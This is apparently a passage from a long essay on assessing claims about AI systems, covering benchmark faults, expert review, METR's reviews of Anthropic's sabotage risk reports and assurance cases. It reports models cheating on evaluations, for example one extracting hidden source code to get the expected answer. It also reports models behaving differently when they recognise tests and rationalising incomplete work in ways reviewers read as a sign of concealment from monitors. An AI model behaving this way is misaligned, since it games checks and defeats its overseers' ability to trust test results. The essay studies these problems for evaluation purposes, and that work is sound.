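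These figures cast doubt on the 80.3% score. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count, that minimum is 14.4%. Some of these passes probably come from tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. Others may come from memory or a lucky guess at a name.

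OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audits the whole set and classes 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable or too narrowly tested. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% covers more kinds of fault, so the two are compatible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

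The maker of the maintenance agent could easily repeat these mistakes by collecting tickets that the customer's engineers have already closed and reusing their tests. Programmers write such tests to check one particular repair, so someone who knows the code should read samples of both the agent's failures and its successes. The tickets should also come from private code that the model's developer cannot have used for training.

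### One model and three time horizons

A test with sound tasks can still produce very different results depending on how the scorer treats cheating. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

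METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
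|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

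Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model completes honestly when it can choose its method. This probably understates its ability, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success measures what the scorer accepts. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would give a fair estimate of honest ability if the model cheated at random, but here it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

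The confidence intervals do not account for this choice. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40, far below the estimate of 270, and more runs would narrow it without bringing the estimates together. Since Claim A is about resolving tickets correctly, a repair that passes because the agent read the hidden tests has to count as a failure. The company also needs to report how it looked for cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

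Even an honest score on coding tasks supports a claim only about similar work. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in daily research than forecasts based on METR's measure would suggest. The comparison is loose because success is harder to define in daily work than on a test, but it agrees with METR's results on open-ended tasks. Anyone who claims that a model can do a day's work should therefore specify the kind of work.

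### What it takes to show that a model cannot do something

A claim that a model cannot do something needs thorough elicitation behind it, because a single genuine success would refute it. A failure may mean only that the tester wrote a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool the model needed.

A tester who asks only once will usually miss an ability that shows in one answer out of a hundred. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment in which repeated trials showed that a model's highest scores came from answers it rarely gave. The model could therefore solve the tasks, but was unlikely to do so on any one attempt.

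More effort can change the result dramatically. When Angell and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74%. Repetition can therefore overcome a trained refusal, but this result does not show how much elicitation adds for a difficult skill, where better tools may matter more than repetition and the model may really lack the ability.

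Testers who report that a model cannot do something should state how many attempts they made, which prompts and tools they used, and whether they trained the model further on the task. Readers can then judge whether an attacker could do more than the testers did.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible problems, which shows that it could pass those tests but is poor evidence that it could make similar repairs in a private project whose history it has never seen.

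### Averages called trustworthiness

Some researchers test many properties and present the combined results as trustworthiness. *DecodingTrust* (2023), by Boxin Wang, Weixin Chen and colleagues, examined GPT models from eight perspectives, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM* (2024), by Yue Huang, Lichao Sun and colleagues, tested truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Liu and others with seven dimensions, including resistance to misuse and adherence to social norms. Because these lists differ, a model's average score depends partly on which one the testers use.

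An average also hides weak scores. If a model scores 95 on seven properties and 15 on privacy, its average is 85, the same as a model that scores 85 on all eight. A hospital that has to protect patients' records should reject the first model. The average has no natural meaning either, because nobody has established how many points of privacy make up for a point of politeness.

A buyer choosing among a hundred models may need a way to shorten the list. An average can help if its weights reflect her own losses, although minimum scores on the properties she cares about would usually work better. Bean and colleagues note that combining several measures of the same property can be useful when no single one is adequate. Their point applies to averaging five tests of privacy, but not to averaging privacy with fairness.

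More recent indexes can be narrower. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take various shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate in the index, 11%, and calls it the "most trustworthy" model. That label goes well beyond the evidence, because a model that rarely cheats may still write bad code or leak passwords.

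Even as a measure of cheating, the 11% depends on the test. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the same model on a different benchmark that is still in development. Both sources place the model among those that cheat least, so their rankings may be more reliable than their rates. A claim that an agent cheats on at most 15% of tasks would be true on one benchmark and false on the other. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, adds that instructing the model, for example to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating, so the rate also depends on how the customer sets up the model.

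### Is it enough to run the system?

In nearly all the tests so far, the testers treat the system as a black box. They choose inputs and examine outputs without asking how the model produced them. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a black-box model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability, meaning an understanding of the model's internal workings, is neither.

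The argument begins with the idea that an AI system is a function. If its random choices count as part of the input, the same input always produces the same output, on any day and on any computer. A function has no motives, so the question of whether to trust it reduces to how it will behave. Shen specifies the desired behaviour in a contract, which consists of a distribution of inputs, the tasks to perform on them and a rule for deciding whether the system has succeeded. The system's trustworthiness is then a probability:

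P(S = 1 | B)

Here S is 1 if the system fulfils the contract, and B is the available evidence about its behaviour. A user who can run the system on any input can collect such evidence without understanding the mechanism. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines in this way, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse until they have enough experience with it to feel they can stop. An explanation of the mechanism, by contrast, may be wrong, so the user also has to decide whether to trust the explanation.

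The claim of necessity is too strong if it means that all good evidence comes from running the system. The ACAS Xu proofs, for instance, came from calculations on the networks' weights. But Shen counts proofs as evidence about behaviour, and anyone who has the weights can also run the network, so the proofs are compatible with a weaker claim about the access an assessor needs.

Whether running the system is sufficient depends on whether the contract is what Shen calls accessible, meaning that the tester has plenty of independent samples of the inputs it covers and a clear definition of the tasks. The tester can then estimate directly how often the system succeeds. If a contract is inaccessible, the tester has to infer the system's behaviour from other inputs, and being able to run the system at will helps less because the right inputs are not available.

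### Models that recognise tests

Current language models often recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of tests that check whether models behave as their developers intend.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, which was unexpected because people usually worry that models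 will behave better when tested.

What the models thought was being tested may explain this result. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases only roughly match the real ones. The comparison is also observational, so the situations that led to a wrong guess may have been harder in other ways.

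Some experiments change only the cue that a model is being tested or watched. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. This is a tentative result from a single task. In a larger experiment with ten mostly older models, Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues varied whether they told the models that someone might monitor their answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the share of answers that followed a given rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over 32 values such as sympathy and autonomy.

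The effect therefore varies in size and even direction, so an assessor cannot correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount. The problem also grows as models improve. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation is better at noticing artificial details, so a model may recognize a test as artificial even if its predecessor did not. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

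All of this is consistent with Shen's premise that the same input gives the same output. A model behaves differently in a test because it can detect some difference between the test input and real input. If the testers could reproduce the real input exactly, including every response from every tool, the model would have to behave as it does in use. When a model recognizes tests, the testers' samples come from a different distribution than real inputs, so a contract they thought was accessible is inaccessible.

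The remedy within Shen's framework is to use more realistic inputs. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. OpenAI warns, however, that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal such a test. The maker of the maintenance agent can do better by running the agent on the customer's live tickets, with the real tools, and having engineers judge its repairs before merging any. This works for Claim A because ordinary tickets are plentiful and a failed repair does little harm if an engineer stops it. Nobody can use this method to test how an agent would respond to a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

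### Evidence from inside the model

When testers cannot make a situation realistic enough, they can try to change how the model represents it. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for a pattern in them that appears when the model is being tested. They then suppress the pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

According to an Anthropic system card quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one pattern in a model, labelled "Testing vs. Conversation", made the model mention less often that it was being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The unmodified model therefore probably did well partly because it recognised the tests, which its answers alone could not have shown.

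This method needs validation as much as any benchmark does. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed other patterns, including random ones, and found much smaller effects, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have produced the same result. But this does not prove that the pattern represents only testing. It might also respond to danger or fiction, and suppressing it could then make the model less careful for reasons unrelated to tests. There is also little reason to assume that researchers' labels for such patterns are accurate in general. In Ladner and Althoff's work on GPT-2, for example, few of the strongest features in one middle layer provably persisted when words were replaced with synonyms.

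In a better check, one team would train a model to misbehave only when a certain cue is absent, and a second team, without knowing the cue, would try to predict the misbehaviour from the model's internals. Researchers could also compare how often a modified model shows a behaviour in tests with how often that behaviour occurs in real use after release, as Williams and colleagues did for their simulations.

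Shen accepts that interpretability can make better use of limited data and can help when a contract is poorly specified. For example, data are limited for a claim about what an agent would do if it were sure nobody was watching, because testers have few realistic cases and the model may recognise those they construct. Internal evidence can add most to such claims, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for them.

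## What does expert review add, and how reliable is it?

Claim C is that the maintenance agent's change summaries omit nothing a maintainer needs in order to approve a change. To check this, someone who knows the code has to read both the change and the summary and decide whether anything missing from the summary matters.

The other claims also depend on judgement. A reviewer has to know the customer's systems to notice that her build server could still delete the shared files, or that no claim covers the passwords in the agent's logs.

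Experts also have to decide how much an odd observation matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete solutions in its reasoning, for example by calling a problem "directionally correct". Anthropic had reported no apparent attempts by the model to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning, but the reviewers thought the habit was somewhat indicative of a tendency towards such concealment. Both sides could agree on how often these phrases appeared and still disagree about what they meant.

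### What reviewers produce

Experts can inspect a design, probe the finished system, estimate probabilities or review a written argument. Each activity leaves a different kind of record.

| Form of review | What the experts do | What they produce | What others need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a design | Read the design or code, looking for ways it could break the claim | A list of faults, with the place and severity of each | The version they read, and who read which part |
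| Probing by specialists | Use the system and try to make it fail in their own field | Examples of failures | Full transcripts, and the access and time they had |
| Elicited probabilities | Estimate how likely an event is, or how large a quantity | Numbers, ideally with reasons | The exact question and each expert's separate answer |
| Review of a written argument | Trace each step from the evidence to the conclusion | A verdict on each claim, with reasons | The argument, the evidence they saw and the rating scale |

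Before anyone ran the program, an engineer inspecting the permission checker could notice that two dots in a path lead out of the assigned directory. If a specialist makes the agent fail, others can check the failure by replaying her transcript. An expert's probability estimates are harder to check at first, but anyone can score the expert once enough of the outcomes are known.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the largest AI models, distinguishes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between reviewing a test's method and running the test again. A reviewer of the method may see that a "capture the flag" hacking exercise rewards skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks, but she will miss a bug that appears only when the test runs. Someone who reruns the test may find the bug but never ask whether the exercise resembles a real attack. A review of the whole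 argument can miss both problems if the reviewers only read the developer's description of its tests.

### Two engineers read 100 summaries

Suppose two senior engineers separately read 100 of the agent's changes and the summary of each. Each engineer passes each summary or flags it for omitting something the maintainer needed.

| | Second engineer passes | Second engineer flags |
|---|---|---|
| **First engineer passes** | 80 | 7 |
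| **First engineer flags** | 7 | 6 |

They agree on 86 summaries, but much of this agreement could be luck. Each of them passes 87%. If they did so at random, they would both pass 0.87 × 0.87, or 75.7%, and both flag 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%, so they would agree on 77.4% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above this level with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

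Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is low here partly because flags are rare. If the engineers had both passed 43 summaries, both flagged 43 and split on the same 14, they would still agree on 86%, but kappa would be 0.72. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 summaries, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. When one engineer flagged a summary, the other also flagged it in only 6 of 13 cases.

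Claim C is still in doubt despite the low kappa, because one real omission is enough to refute it. If the engineers name the same missing fact in even one of the six summaries they both flagged, and are right that the maintainer needed it, the claim is false.

The engineers' disagreement would matter a great deal if the company retreated to the weaker claim that at most 10% of summaries omit something necessary. Counting only the summaries that both engineers flagged gives 6%, with a Wilson interval from 2.8% to 12.5%, which neither supports nor refutes the claim. Counting those that either engineer flagged gives 20%, with an interval from 13.3% to 28.9%, which refutes it. The two intervals do not overlap, so reading more summaries would not help until somebody decides which flags are correct.

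Even 20% may be too low, because both engineers may have missed the same omissions. The second engineer flagged 6 of the 13 summaries the first had flagged, or 46%. If every flag is correct and the engineers notice omissions independently, her own 13 flags should be about 46% of all the faulty summaries. That makes about 28 faulty summaries, of which the engineers found 20 and both missed eight. (Ecologists estimate fish populations from two catches in the same way.) The true number is probably higher if some omissions are harder to spot than others, and it is lower if some flags are false alarms.

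A third engineer could settle the 14 disputed summaries if the first two wrote down the missing fact in each case before discussing it. Their notes might show that one thinks a maintainer needs to know about every change in speed, while the other cares only about changes in behaviour. Their disagreement would then come from the wording of Claim C, not from carelessness. The company could define a necessary fact as one that would have changed the maintainer's decision, then have the engineers judge a new set of summaries.

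### How far experts agree about AI output

Experts often disagree when they judge the same answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, and for some of these criteria, several physicians judged whether the same answer met them. Pairs of physicians agreed roughly 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the category.

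Some of the disagreement may come from the cases rather than the physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. If the same is true of software, the company could improve its review by giving the engineers the original ticket and the relevant code along with each summary.

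In *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced each one. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen between two pieces at random.

Given these figures, a single expert's verdict on an AI system's output is weak evidence in a close case. The figures are not an upper limit on how well experts can judge, because the tasks vary and some of the work was probably close in quality. Even high agreement would not prove the experts right, because people with the same training can miss the same problems.

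### Cooke's method

The company can test its reviewers by secretly removing a necessary fact from some summaries and counting how often each engineer notices. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, applies the same idea to experts' probability estimates in his "classical model". Before estimating the unknown quantities, the experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know.

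For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her low figure, 45% between her low and middle figures, 45% between her middle and high figures, and 5% above her high figure. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from those proportions at least as much as she did.

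Suppose one expert answers 20 questions, and the true values fall into her four intervals 1, 9, 8 and 2 times. Her score is about 0.83. A more confident colleague gives ranges so narrow that five true values fall into each of her four intervals. Half of the true values therefore lie outside ranges she thought 90% likely to contain them, and her score is about 0.0001.

Cooke weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, although their answers stay on record. The organisers combine the remaining experts' probability distributions using these weights.

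In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke used 33 studies to compare weighting experts by performance with simple averaging. Performance weighting did better in 32 of them, but it was scored on the same questions used to set the weights, which favored it. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness.

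The weighted combination's advantage came from narrower ranges, and on the questions held back it was less well calibrated than the simple average. That may be a good trade for someone planning a budget, but an assessor who needs to know whether a failure rate might be ten times higher than the company says could reasonably prefer the average. Cooke is also testing his own method, and Robert Clemen, in a 2008 comment on it, had found a less convincing advantage on questions not used to set the weights.

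Even so, asking experts questions with known answers is useful however the organisers weight the experts' answers, because it reveals who is far too sure of themselves. The questions have to resemble the real ones, because an engineer who can estimate how many bug reports a project gets each month may have no idea how likely an AI agent is to sabotage it.

### Experts on the progress of AI

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other forecasts) how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

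One such surprise is weak evidence, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen. But later errors have been in the same direction. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts may also be wrong about what models can already do. In a 2025 study of biological risk by the same institute, most experts did not expect an AI to match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests showed that a model had already done so. The experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had this ability. Someone who relied on their forecast of when AI would reach that level would have kept using the 0.3% estimate for years after the 1.5%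 estimate applied.

Benchmarks can overstate practical ability, so these experts may have been less wrong about AI's effects than about its scores. Their record is still a good reason for an assessor to measure a capability before asking anyone to estimate its consequences. If nobody can measure the capability, the assessor should be wary of an expert's confidence that a model lacks it.

### The Nimrod

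On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The designers had left fuel close to a source of ignition, and the danger had existed for decades.

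BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to find the design flaws, and thought careful work would have found them. Instead, BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the work.

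Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became paperwork to confirm that assumption. A long service record is good evidence that common failures are absent, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot duct, which the people preparing the safety case should have looked for.

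The safety engineer Nancy Leveson links such failures to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" instead. A new name may not change much, but an assessor can ask a reviewer to find the most plausible way the conclusion could be false.

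QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should have corrected the bias. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role, failed to read BAE Systems' reports, and sent an inadequately briefed person to the meeting at which the customer accepted the work. It later supported the sign-off. Anyone who saw only QinetiQ's name on the documents would have concluded that two organisations had checked for hazards, but in effect only BAE Systems had, and it had done so badly.

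Inquiries study disasters, so we can't use the Nimrod inquiry to estimate how often reviewed safety cases miss a serious hazard. It does show that a reviewer's approval is worth very little without a record of what the reviewer read and which conclusions they tried to disprove.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain much of that record. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts.

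When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers separately rated whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether they agreed. They found the information sufficient for all four of Anthropic's main claims, but their verdicts on rigor and agreement varied.

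| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the reasoning | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
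| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

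That survey is the main subject of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been 1% or 49%. Anthropic also told them at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

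Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

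METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this conclusion largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have hidden how weak the published argument was, and that some of the evidence came from use after release, too late to help decide whether the release was safe.

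Later reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, the reviewers had extensive non-public data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they spent about 11 weeks on the data and also interviewed staff.

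The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the public report understated how much AI development was speeding up. They may have found more to dispute because they had greater access, though the models had also changed since the earlier reviews.

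Readers cannot check all of this. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about its estimates of the acceleration, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's earlier reviews in 2026. It did not use that right, and in October it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors and let them publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

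### AI models as reviewers

AI models already do some of this review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and uncovered many cases of cheating.

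On some tasks, AI reviewers agree with experts almost as often as the experts agree with one another. The automatic grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. In *HealthBench*, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven areas. Both graders are from 2025, and newer models may do better. But human reviewers often disagree with one another, so matching them is a modest achievement, and it gives little evidence about omissions that they also missed.

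Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by having people insert known bugs into code. A model trained to criticise code caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. This suggests that, for Claim C, an AI could identify possible omissions and an engineer could confirm them.

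The AI reviewer should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above those by others, even when people judged the two equally good. The preference grew as the researchers trained the models to recognise their own writing.

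Choosing a model from another company may not make its errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If two AI reviewers replaced the engineers, the estimate that both missed eight faulty summaries could therefore be far too low, because it assumes that the reviewers miss things independently. The company would learn more by removing necessary facts from summaries and counting how many of the omissions both reviewers missed.

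## How are proofs, tests and expert judgements combined?

The company now has a test result for Claim A, a proof for Claim B and its engineers' judgements about Claim C. The customer must decide whether to let the agent work on her code. An assurance case links the evidence to that decision. It is a structured argument that starts from a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. If the top claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

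*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) connects their wider use to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee had observed that firms complied without thinking when the law prescribed particular precautions, and that the prescriptions were often out of date by the time they took effect. A firm writing a safety case must instead find the hazards itself, choose its own precautions and explain why they are enough.

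### A case for the maintenance agent

The top claim might be that this version of the agent is good enough for this customer to use on the named class of tickets, provided a maintainer approves every change. The three claims come below it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it resolves at least 80% of the tickets | It resolved 425 of 500 independent test tickets | Future tickets will resemble the test tickets | The agent had seen the hidden checks |
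| B: it never writes outside its directory | A machine-checked proof about the permission checker | The agent has no other way to write | The customer's test suite, which the agent runs, can write anywhere |
| C: its summaries omit nothing the maintainer needs | Two engineers read 300 new summaries and found no omission | The engineers would have noticed an omission | Both engineers missed the same omission |

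The step from these claims to the top claim needs its own justification because it assumes the customer has no other important needs, such as keeping her passwords out of the agent's logs.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. A file that the agent wrote in the wrong directory would be what engineers call a rebutting defeater, because it would show that Claim B is false. If the agent had seen the hidden checks, that would be an undercutting defeater, because Claim A might still be true but the 425 successes would no longer give much reason to believe it.

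The company can answer the defeater about the test suite by running every program the agent starts under the same permission checker. Its engineers spend a week trying to write outside the directory from within a test, and fail. The defeater and the answer stay in the written case, so anyone who later wants to change this arrangement can see that Claim B depends on it.

The company has not yet answered the defeater under Claim C, and nobody has tested the two engineers with planted omissions. Even if the engineers are excellent, 300 clean summaries only support an omission rate of at most about 1 in 100, and Claim C allows no omissions. The case is unfinished until the company weakens Claim C to allow that rate or finds another kind of evidence, even if the evidence for the other two claims is good.

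### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way of building such cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing ordinary assurance cases work poorly for security and for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes their method as three layers in a fixed order. Reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters, and only then consider putting numbers on their confidence.

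Checking the logic means asking, for each step, whether the parent claim would have to be true if the claims below it were. This check does not assess the quality of the evidence. The step from Claims A, B and C to the top claim fails as it stands, but passes once the company adds a claim that the three cover everything important to the customer. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a sideclaim, and the company has to defend it too.

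To weigh the evidence, reviewers separate what somebody measured, such as 425 passes on 500 tickets, from the claim that the measurement is supposed to support. They can judge the step between the two by comparing how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a model of software testing that uses made-up numbers. In the model, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33.1% of the time. Passing raises the probability that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%. The test is weak because about a third of incorrect programs pass it. When the model required, before testing began, that the specification be easy to test, only 13.3% of incorrect programs passed.

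Every defeater must be answered or accepted as a residual doubt with negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the number of small doubts as well as each one individually, because ten unresolved minor warnings from an analysis tool may be tolerable when a hundred are not. The finished case should also be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment.

How demanding this standard is depends largely on what counts as "credible". Reviewers can only test a case against information that somebody has thought of, and the designers of the reverse-thrust system that failed at Warsaw presumably thought that their assumption about landing gear was safe. Claim B can come fairly close to the standard because it concerns a small component and relies on few assumptions. For Claim A, one credible report that the test tickets had leaked would reopen the question.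 Indefeasibility is therefore more useful as an instruction to keep looking for such information than as a property that reviewers can certify.

### The arithmetic of doubt

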